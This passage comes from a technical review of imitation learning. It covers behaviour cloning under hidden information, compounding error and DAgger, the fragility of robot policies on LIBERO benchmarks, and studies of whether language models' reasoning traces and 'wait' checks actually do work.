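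Russo attributes the failures that Paster and colleagues found to this kind of mismatch between the filter's criterion and the player's objective. That doesn't fit their results on 2048, where the two are the same because the player earns 1 for success and nothing otherwise. The more likely cause there is that filtering for successful games improves the policy only modestly. Suppose half the recorded games came from a player who succeeds 80% of the time and half from one who succeeds 30% of the time. The better player would supply 73% of the successful games. A policy that imitated the better player in a random 73% of games and the weaker player in the rest would succeed about 66% of the time. ESPER can separate the players and imitate only the better one. The two papers are compatible, but a guarantee that filtering won't reduce performance is modest when the recordings already contain a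 much better policy.

### The master's queen

Russo's theorem also assumes that the demonstrator chose each action based only on the situation *s* that the learner sees. Human experts often know more than that. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, explains that chess players rarely give up their queen, the strongest piece, because doing so breaks the rule against exchanging a more valuable piece for less valuable ones. When masters do give it up, they have usually seen a reason to break the rule.

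Consider an invented example. Masters give up the queen only when a winning combination exists, which is the case in 0.1% of positions, and they win 90% of those games. They win half of the others. Anyone who gives up the queen without a combination wins 1% of the time. The learner can't tell which positions contain a combination. In the recordings,

$$P(\text{win}\mid\text{sacrifice})=0.90$$

but if the learner sacrifices its queen at a random moment,

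$$P(\text{win}\mid do(\text{sacrifice}))=0.001\times0.90+0.999\times0.01\approx0.011$$

The sacrifice wins 90% of the time for the masters and 1.1% of the time for the learner.

A clone trained on all the masters' games gives up its queen in 0.1% of positions, as they do, but at random. Training only on the games they won raises this to 0.18%, because sacrifices are more common in won games. In games of 40 moves, the first clone throws away its queen about 4% of the time and the second about 7%. Russo's formula would predict a small improvement from filtering for wins, but it makes the clone worse. The formula doesn't apply because it assumes that the learner can distinguish the same situations as the masters, and this clone can't.

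Nothing on a chessboard is hidden, so a learner with enough capacity and enough games could in principle learn to recognise the combinations, and the theorem would then apply. But a policy that can't recognise them can't use that information. Even strong human players can see the whole board and miss important ideas, as one grandmaster in the AlphaZero study missed the program's ideas in two positions.

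Methods that correct for luck don't prevent this error. A method that picks the action with the best recorded results would compare 90% with 50% and give up the queen. CQL also estimates the value of actions from recorded results, so its only protection is that its estimates are generally conservative. ESPER would need failed sacrifices in the data to lower the average for that group, and the masters made hardly any sacrifices without a combination.

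Economists have long dealt with the same difficulty. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes how the choices in economic data often correlate with unobserved factors that also affect the outcome, a problem economists call endogeneity. To address it, they look for variation in the choices that is unrelated to those factors. Reinforcement learning researchers could usually ignore the problem because they had a simulator in which they could try any action as often as they liked, but they face it when they train on a fixed set of expert recordings.

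With practice, the chess learner would quickly stop making most of its sacrifices. In its own games, a sacrifice wins 1.1% of the time, so one round of success conditioning on those games would cut sacrifices from 0.18% of positions to 0.004%. But the learner would give up good sacrifices along with bad ones, because it still couldn't tell them apart.

The same reasoning supports training language models on their own correct answers rather than on human ones. The model chose each word of its own answers based on the preceding text, so the learner has all the information the demonstrator had. Russo's guarantee then applies to the method, as long as the test for correctness measures what the developers want.

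### When a policy takes its own guess as evidence

Hidden information can cause a further error after the policy has acted. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. The recordings used to train a model show the expert opening each box half the time and always finding a prize inside.

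Now the model has to choose for itself. It picks a box at random, since it doesn't know where the prize is. Then it predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because an opened box always did. The correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an intervention:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\tfrac12$$

The expert knew what was in the boxes, so the expert's choice was evidence about their contents. The model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, even though it chose at random. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. In the chess example, a learner that had thrown away its queen at random would play on as if it had a winning combination, because the masters always had one when they gave up their queens.

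A second example shows how the error can persist despite contrary evidence. A player chooses among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. An imperfect expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates this expert has to play without knowing which arm is best. The table shows how one pull changes the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any given other arm, is the best.

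| Result of the pull | The model counts its own choice as evidence | The model treats its choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | Odds multiplied by 18 | Odds multiplied by 3 |
| Pays nothing | Odds multiplied by 2 | Odds divided by 3 |

The left-hand figures include a factor of 6 because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if that arm is the best. This factor outweighs the evidence against the arm when it pays nothing. A model that mistakenly applies this factor to its own pulls becomes more confident in an arm with every pull, whether or not the arm pays.

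Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 pulls. In one run, the model that counted its own choices as evidence pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times and arm 1 was the best. It settled on a wrong arm in another run and found the best one in the third. The version that treated its choices as interventions tried more arms at first and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs. Six short runs only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic in the table explains it.

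Return-conditioned policies can make the same mistake before they act. When designers ask for a high return, the model treats the request as evidence that hidden circumstances are favourable. Language models process their own earlier sentences the same way they process other people's, and Ortega and colleagues suggest this is one source of confident false answers.

The error does little harm if the policy's observations soon reveal what the expert knew. For example, a driver's destination is hidden from a policy at first, but road signs and spoken directions may make it clear. The danger is greatest when the observations are ambiguous and the policy's own actions seem to be the strongest clue to what the expert knew.

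### Asking an expert who knows

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that avoids self-delusion. The learner, which can't see the hidden fact, assigns a probability to each action the expert might take and then acts on its own choice. After the environment responds, the expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what the right action would have been, and the loss depends on the probability the learner had given that action. Since the learner's own actions are now unrelated to the hidden fact, it learns not to treat them as evidence of that fact and to rely on their results instead.

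The procedure resembles DAgger, in which an expert also labels situations that the learner has reached, but it addresses the bias from hidden information. DAgger deals with mistakes that carry a policy away from the recorded situations, so DAgger matters less as the policy gets better at predicting the expert, while the bias from hidden information remains.

However, this training would not stop the chess player from losing its queen to bad sacrifices. The masters would still sacrifice in 0.1% of the positions that the learner reached, and a learner that couldn't recognise those positions would match their rate by sacrificing at random. It would learn, though, to stop playing for a win that isn't available. The method works much better on the slot machines because the best arm stays the same throughout and each result helps to identify it, whereas a chess combination available in one position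 is gone in the next.

The training also needs an expert who is available to answer. Recordings alone aren't enough, because once the learner does something the recorded expert didn't do, the rest of the recording shows what followed a different action. Switching to another recording that contains the learner's action doesn't help, since the expert in that one may have known something different. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a collection with every possible sequence of events would have this flaw. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what the expert might have known, and in 2021 they considered building these into training an open problem.

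## Why does a copied behaviour break down when the situation changes?

A program that learned to play the video game *Super Mario Bros.* by imitation often got stuck against obstacles instead of jumping over them. Its teacher was a planning program that always jumped from some distance away, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The recordings never showed Mario right next to an obstacle, so the learner had no example of how to get free. More recordings of the same teacher didn't help, because they lacked that situation too.

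When a cloned policy makes a mistake, it may reach a situation that no expert visited, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error.

### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step is scored from 0 (it goes well) to 1 (it is wasted). In the situations that the expert meets, the policy picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of steps on average. Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would do and stays in those situations. In the worst case, it never returns to them after that mistake and wastes every remaining step.

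The chance that the policy has made a mistake by step *t* is at most the sum of the chances at each step so far. Over the whole task those chances add up to Tε, so the sum at any earlier step can't be larger. If C is the expected total cost,

$$C(\pi)-C(\text{expert})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(\text{mistake by step }t)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}T\varepsilon=T^2\varepsilon$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a copied policy's total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Doubling the length can quadruple the error, because the policy has twice as many chances to go wrong and twice as many steps that a mistake can spoil.

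Take ε = 0.001 and T = 100. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of runs contain at least one. If the policy never recovers, it loses 4.9 steps on average:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\bigl(1-0.999^t\bigr)\approx4.9$$

If each mistake cost only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be 0.1.

| Steps in the task | Runs with a mistake | Steps lost if the policy never recovers | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step | Bound T²ε |
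|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

A policy can reach the bound of 10 for 100 steps. One that errs 10% of the time on the first step and never again also has an average error of 0.001, and it can lose all 100 steps in a tenth of its runs, an average of 10 per run.

### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

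DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, puts the learner's own mistakes into the training data. It works in rounds:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy by cloning.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

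If a clone left gaps in its StarCraft walls, those gaps would soon appear in its games, and the experts' answers would show how to close them.

To see why this can reduce the growth from quadratic to linear, let ε now be the policy's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a series of runs in which the expert takes over one step later each time. Each delay adds one more action by the policy. That action is wrong with probability ε on average and then costs at most *u*. Adding up all T delays gives

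$$C(\pi)\le C(\text{expert})+uT\varepsilon$$

With the same numbers as before, the loss is at most 0.1 steps when *u* = 1 and 0.5 steps when *u* = 5. But if a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

The two bounds also use different error rates. Cloning only has to match the expert in situations the expert meets, while DAgger also has to match the expert in odd situations, so its ε may be larger. DAgger's guarantee requires that some policy of the chosen type can match the expert well in both, and that training runs for a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*.

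Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. The program learned to steer from screen images by copying a person. Training on more of the person's laps didn't reduce the program's falls, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 labelled images per round, the program stopped falling after 15 rounds. In Mario, a program trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the program influences its next input only through its guess at the previous letter, so we would expect a smaller gain if DAgger works by correcting feedback from the program's own mistakes.

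DAgger takes up the expert's time. Fifteen rounds of the racing game took about 15,000 steering answers from an expert who wasn't driving the kart. In Mario the expert was a program, so its answers took up nobody's time, but a surgeon's or a crane driver's would. DAgger also has to let a bad policy act, which is harmless in a game but can break a real robot. HG-DAgger, a variant for real robots, has a person take over when the policy goes wrong and uses only those corrections. It reached only 20% when Guo and colleagues used it to retrain a plug-inserting robot on two hours of corrections.

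### When plain cloning is enough

The quadratic bound holds ε fixed as the task gets longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* counts whole runs instead of steps and shows that holding ε fixed can be too pessimistic. Let ρ be the chance that a run contains at least one disagreement between the policy and the expert. Since a run without disagreement earns exactly what the expert would have earned, the policy's expected shortfall is at most Rρ, where R is the most reward a run can earn.

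The key step in the proof is that ρ is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because both see the same situations until they first disagree. Expert recordings are therefore enough to estimate it. For cloning with the usual logarithmic loss, the result is

$$\text{shortfall}\le\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of recorded runs, |Π| the number of candidate policies and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. The length of the task matters only if longer tasks bring more reward. If 9.5% of runs contain a disagreement, a policy loses at most 9.5 steps in a 100-step task and 95 in a 1,000-step task. The loss grows tenfold, not a hundredfold.

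This requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, one network used at every step, and a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. Under these conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on cloning across all problems. The paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game are consistent with the theory, because the copy's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. The shortfall did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, probably because longer strings need a more complicated expert.

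In those experiments, the copy had the same network design as its expert, so the third condition held automatically. Human experts seldom meet it, because they often react to things the policy can't observe, such as a horn. Some error then remains no matter how many recordings there are. When that error is measured in the standard way, the paper's bound again multiplies it by the length of the task.

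DAgger can also have an advantage that doesn't depend on length. In the paper's two-step example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct on the second step. A cloned policy has to learn the pattern, while a policy trained with DAgger needs far fewer runs because it can get the first step wrong and learn the correction.

### Why robot movements are harder to copy

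A chess policy can pick the same move as an expert, but a robot policy that outputs joint angles will almost never match an expert's angles exactly. It disagrees with the expert slightly in every run, so ρ is 1 and the bound is useless. The robot's success depends instead on whether small deviations stay small.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learned policy's small errors can grow, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. They use two systems that look identical in the recordings. Each has an expert who keeps it stable but whose actions would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth, non-random policy that imitates well will therefore destabilise one of the systems, and its deviations will grow exponentially. At 10%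 growth per step, a deviation of a thousandth of a millimetre becomes almost 14 millimetres after 100 steps.

When the researchers simulated such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning failed badly. Diffusion policies did better, especially when they carried out four or eight actions before observing the system again, which gives it time to settle. But doing nothing, or acting at random, eventually beat every learned policy. Recordings that vary enough around the expert's usual path also prevent the problem, as long as the expert's own actions keep the system stable. If the system can be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

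These proofs concern specially constructed systems, so they don't show that every cloned robot will fail. The walking robot in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also had continuous actions, but its errors didn't grow with time. The theorem is still a reason to vary the demonstrations and use the more elaborate policies.

### Robots that repeat the training movement

So far, the policy has reached unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes, but researchers can also change the situation before it starts. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The models tested on it are mainly vision-language-action models, such as π0, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Many score above 90%, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with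 the objects moved so little that a person would hardly notice.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of these tasks one at a time. The table gives success rates for three of the ten models it tested. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that also uses a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
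| Camera position | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

The fairly good scores for reworded instructions were misleading. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involved picking up a named object. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually still carried out the original task. If a policy can recognise the training task from the scene, training does little to teach it to use the instruction.

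Zhou and colleagues found even clearer signs of a memorised movement. They replaced the target object with an unrelated one, moved it, removed it, or turned the instruction into nonsense, and the arm followed nearly the same path every time. Reaching for a missing object, like walling off a base against flying enemies, repeats an action in a situation where it can't work. When the objects were moved, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded on the set of tasks with varying goals.

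The policies evidently use what they see to carry out a movement, but much less to decide which movement the task needs, so "memorised" is a little too strong. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, success fell almost to zero, which wouldn't happen if the arm were just playing back a recording. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts using the wrist camera.

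*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) explains that rewording an instruction or changing an object's appearance usually leaves the required movement unchanged, while swapping the objects' places or naming a different goal requires a new one. In a comparison from *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), the policy π0 scored 90.5% both with reworded instructions and with changed appearances, but 0% both with swapped positions and with different goals.

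After a change, a policy also tends to succeed in most attempts or in none. With objects in new places, π0's successor π0.5 succeeded in at least 88% of attempts at three of Zhou and colleagues' tasks and never succeeded at five others. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT scored above 80% under eleven of 22 changes made before the movement started and 0% under seven.

### How far newer policies have come

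Newer models have lost much of the fragility seen in the earlier LIBERO-Plus results. π0 scored 53.6% over the whole benchmark in 2025. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports 85.7% for π0.5, but warns that a success rate can hide clumsier movements. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a newer model, compared with 98.2% on the unchanged tasks. Altering the starting pose had hurt π0 most, but this newer model succeeds from 96.2% of the altered poses.

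Training on varied recordings helps with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% in tests with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% in tests with altered starting poses.

Tasks that need a new movement remain much harder. The next table shows LIBERO-PRO scores averaged over the benchmark's four sets of tasks. The first three rows come from *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), and the others from *HABILIS Brain 0* and *Leap-VLA* (2026).

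| Policy | Objects swap places | Instruction names a different goal |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 42.3% | 47.8% |
| HABILIS Brain 0 | 18.1% | 21.5% |
| Leap-VLA | 9.5% | 20.4% |

Part of π0.5's failure with new goals came from how the test was run. *RageVLA* (2026) cites a re-evaluation in which its score rose from 4% to 26% when the instruction came from the file that defines the task instead of the file's name. Small differences between policies in this column may therefore reflect how each team ran the test. But 26% is still far below the 96% that π0.5 scored on reworded instructions in the same re-evaluation, so the policy does handle new movements worse than old ones.

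### What GPT-6 Astra's 99.6% covers

GPT-6 Astra reached 99.6% on one LIBERO-Plus task, involving a mug and a microwave, under altered camera positions and starting poses. Guo and colleagues chose this task and two others because π0.5 did worst on them. Of the three tasks' 260 variants, 182 were used for human corrections and 78 for testing. The corrections went into the prompts, so it is misleading to describe the result as 99.6% "on LIBERO-Plus with prompt engineering alone", as the paper does. The full benchmark has 10,030 tasks and five further kinds of change, so the 99.6% can't be compared with ΔWAM's 87.8%.

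GPT-6 Astra scored 94.8% before any corrections on a task chosen because it had defeated a policy trained on LIBERO's recordings. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra no training on those recordings. Unlike that policy, it specifies a position for the gripper and leaves the movement to other software, so it has no memorised path to repeat. It did much worse where precision mattered. In another simulator, it never attached a camera to a tripod until it received corrections, which raised its success rate to 50%. That looks like a lack of fine control rather than a copied habit.

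### Does broad pretraining remove the failure?

π0.5 learned from a wider range of data than π0 and copes much better with new cameras and starting poses, which suggests that broad pretraining helps. It isn't the only way to get there, since ΔWAM did slightly better without large-scale pretraining on robot data. And neither result settles what happens when the task needs a new movement.

The low LIBERO-PRO scores are also inconclusive, because π0 and π0.5 were trained further on LIBERO's narrow recordings before the test. That training may have taught them to ignore the instruction, just as two small batches of demonstrations taught a pretrained π0 to rely on the camera viewpoint. If so, the remedy is to change this final training rather than expand the pretraining. Testing the same pretrained model on new goals before and after its LIBERO training could check this.

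There is better evidence that some failures move to rarer situations. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes and found that two together usually did more harm than their separate effects would predict. For example, if each change alone halves the success rate, both together would leave less than a quarter of it. Broad data can cover each change much more easily than the combinations. Seven features with five settings each have only 35 settings to record, but 78,125 combinations.

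Making failures rarer still helps a lot, and may be enough for a short task. But people give better policies longer tasks. Suppose training cuts the error rate per step from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the task grows from 100 steps to 1,000. A mistake still occurs in about 9.5% of runs, and a policy that can't recover from it now loses an average of 48 steps per run instead of 4.9.

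## Do language models copy the form of good reasoning and good work without its function?

Language models learn from much broader data than robot policies, but they also begin by imitating, usually in two stages. First, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of human text. This is behavioural cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Then the model learns from a smaller set of chosen demonstrations from people or a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's demonstrations is called distillation.

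Many demonstrations now include a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer. In a good trace, the model splits the problem into cases, turns back after a dead end, and often writes "wait" before rechecking a step. These habits are tactics, like a StarCraft wall, and their purpose is to reach the right answer. A model can learn to write "wait" in roughly the right places without learning to find mistakes.

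### Damaged reasoning traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged reasoning traces to find out which parts of them a model learns from. They made several altered versions of a set of 4,618 correct maths solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then trained the same general language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each version and tested it on four collections of maths problems.

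| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 54.2% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Other traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two-thirds of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

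(The paper's table prints 56.7% for the starting model, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%.)

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its steps. The direction of the result is convincing, but its size is easy to overstate. Undamaged traces added only 12.1 points, so the 4.3 points lost to corrupted digits are about a third of the benefit, while shuffling removed about five-sixths. The scores are also noisy. Removing a fifth of the keywords gave 62.3% and removing half gave 65.9%, although removing fewer should do less harm. One of the four tests has only 30 problems, so each one moves its score by 3.3 points.

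The digit experiment doesn't show that numbers are unimportant either. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one, then

$$P(\text{right digit})=0.3+0.7\times0.1=0.37,\qquad P(\text{any given wrong digit})=0.7\times0.1=0.07$$

In the demonstrations, the right digit is still more than five times as likely as any other, so it remains the best prediction for a model that can work it out. The score collapses once all the digits are random, when each has a probability of 0.1 and the right digit no longer has an advantage.

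The model trained on shuffled traces was the clearest case of form without function. More than 92% of its answers opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Compared with the starting model, the model trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps missing used reasoning keywords 45 times as often and wrote nine times as much, but scored slightly lower. The model trained on traces with steps from other traces wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1" and referred back to approaches it had never tried.

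But these models were copying a fault in their demonstrations. The researchers divided the traces into steps wherever the text turned back or checked itself, so many steps begin with a word like "Wait", and a shuffled trace will often open with one. Cloning reproduced this pattern. AlphaStar's gaps need a different explanation, because it had learned from people who mostly knew how to close a wall. The experiment shows that a model will learn a habit without its function if the function is missing from the demonstrations, but not how often this happens when the demonstrations are good.

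### Traces that belong to another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, gave models traces with no connection to the problem at all. They used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid, where software can check every step of the working. The demonstrations came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells that it knows how to reach and repeatedly expands the one with the lowest value of

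$$f=g+h$$

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Each time it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, it prints the cell's coordinates and these two numbers. The printout is the trace, and the path to the goal is the answer.

The researchers trained small networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some networks saw only the answers, some saw each maze with its own trace, and some saw each maze with a trace from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. The table gives the share of new mazes where each network found a legal path. The last column covers only the familiar type of maze and gives the share of legal paths that came after a valid trace.

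| Mazes used in training | Traces | Same type of maze | Cave-like mazes, new to the network | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Without loops | Own | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Randomly placed walls | Own | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | From another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

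Writing a trace helped the network a great deal, but it could evidently write out a search through an imaginary maze and still find its way through the real one. One possible reason is that each extra token gives the network another round of calculation, which it can use for something other than what the token describes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the trace may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, even if it means nothing to a reader.

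Even networks trained on the right traces didn't fully learn the algorithm. On mazes that needed a longer search than any in training, one network found a path only 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those paths came after a valid trace. But a single illegal operation makes a trace invalid, and a trace of 4,250 tokens has 850 operations at five tokens each. An error rate below one in a thousand would be enough to invalidate about half of such traces, so the network imitated A\* closely but unreliably.

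These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose model got much worse when its traces contained steps from other problems. The reason may be that Li and colleagues mixed steps from many solutions, so that a trace contradicted itself, whereas each swapped maze trace was a complete and orderly search. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the traces, using a smaller set of 50,000 mazes. A few swapped traces lowered accuracy, but as the share grew, accuracy recovered until it matched or exceeded that of the normal network. Another possibility is that Li and colleagues' model could already solve problems in words, and confusing demonstrations damaged that ability, while the maze networks had no such ability to damage. However, Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning a pretrained model, Qwen3 8B. Swapping whole traces in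 Li and colleagues' maths data would test the two explanations directly.

A higher score after training on traces is therefore poor evidence that the steps do what they appear to do. But the maze experiment does not show that large models make no use of their traces, since a network can learn to use intermediate steps when they are relevant.

A worked example in the prompt can also lead a model to copy steps that don't fit the problem it has to solve. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that was asked about divisibility by 22 after seeing an example about making two four-digit numbers from the digits 1 to 8 with the smallest possible difference. The model reused the example's trick of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18, and concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. The paper presents this as a shortcut copied into a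 problem where it doesn't apply.

But if the number uses each of the eight digits once, the conclusion is correct. A number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference is even and can only be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would leave one group adding up to 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. Both sums are therefore 18. The model may have taken a correct step for a bad reason, but we can't tell from a single trace.

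### Does "wait" change anything?

When reasoning models check their answers to maths problems, they usually leave them unchanged. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight models and compared each answer a model stated with the next one in the same solution. In more than 90% of these pairs the answer stayed the same, and for most models fewer than 2% went from wrong to right. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

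A check that confirms an answer can still be a real check. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, even a perfect check will confirm 80% of its answers. But these checks correct few errors. If re-checking raised that model's accuracy from 80% to 83%, it would correct only 3 of every 20 wrong answers. Kang and colleagues also found that the models re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what a careful person would do.

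In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a model has settled on its answer. They trained a probe, a small network that reads another network's internal activity, to predict the final answer from an unfinished reasoning trace. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe could usually predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text revealed it. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 went through all four options three times, but the probe gave R1's eventual choice a probability above 90% from the first step. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe initially predicted the answer little better than the text did, and both predictions improved as the trace went on. So a model may write out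 reasoning for an easy question after it has settled on an answer, but use that reasoning to work out the answer to a hard one.

Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation. On MMLU, these made up 2.0% of steps in answers where the probe's confidence was high throughout and 4.5% in the others. This is some evidence that R1 changes course more often when there is something to resolve. It doesn't show that changing course resolves it, because the researchers found no consistent order between these steps and shifts in the probe's prediction. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that before the probability of the answer jumps, "wait" usually introduces another idea or extends the current one, and afterwards it mostly introduces a double-check or a restatement.

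Newer models also write decorative steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates how much each step of a reasoning trace affects the final prediction and finds that over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on a maths test have almost no effect. Across the models studied, removing the half of the steps with the smallest estimated effect largely preserved performance.

Checks in the middle of a solution look more useful. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to divide 1,260 traces into small steps and label how the steps depend on each other. Reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and went back over a whole answer about 6 times. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the original statement was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer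 (20% against 5%). These percentages cover only the checks that led to a correction, so they don't show how many other checks missed an error. A language model judged whether the steps were right, though the researchers verified samples by hand.

This result is compatible with Kang and colleagues' result, because a model may already have fixed the mistakes it can find by the time it has a complete answer.

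d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, are more sceptical. They trained small models on maths, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way, and looked for traces in which the model changed its approach. With their smallest model, traces with such a change were right 2.6% of the time and the others 16.4%.

That comparison is misleading because about 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a change. On maths alone, traces with a change still did much worse (14.4% against 32.7%), but on crosswords they did better (20.1% against 9.6%). Even on maths, the change may be a result of poor performance rather than its cause, since a model is more likely to change its approach when an attempt is already going badly.

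The researchers also ran the model a second time with an added sentence telling it to reconsider, and its accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 correct ones wrong. Adding the sentence is closer to *do(wait)* than counting "wait" in ordinary traces. A comparison with a second run that added a neutral sentence would show whether the gain came from the request to reconsider or just from the extra attempt.

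### Where "wait" comes from, and what sets it off

If "wait" has a function, a model should write it more often after a mistake than after a correct step. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited, Not Invented* by taking the correct beginning of a solution, making a copy with one arithmetic error, and letting the model continue each version. This test, like deleting a depot from a finished StarCraft wall, changes one thing and keeps everything else the same.

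OLMo-3 7B is useful here because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. Its base version, which had learned only by predicting text, wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47.1% of cases with an error and 19.9% of cases without one. The difference,

$$P(\text{wait}\mid do(\text{error}))-P(\text{wait}\mid do(\text{no error}))=0.27$$

is the counterpart of the score for purpose in the StarCraft tests. A model that had picked up "wait" as mere decoration would score about 0. The base version had therefore learned part of the word's function through imitation alone, but it missed more than half the errors and raised many false alarms. After reinforcement learning, the difference was 0.48. The test covers only simple arithmetic errors, and it records whether the word appears, not whether the model then finds the mistake.

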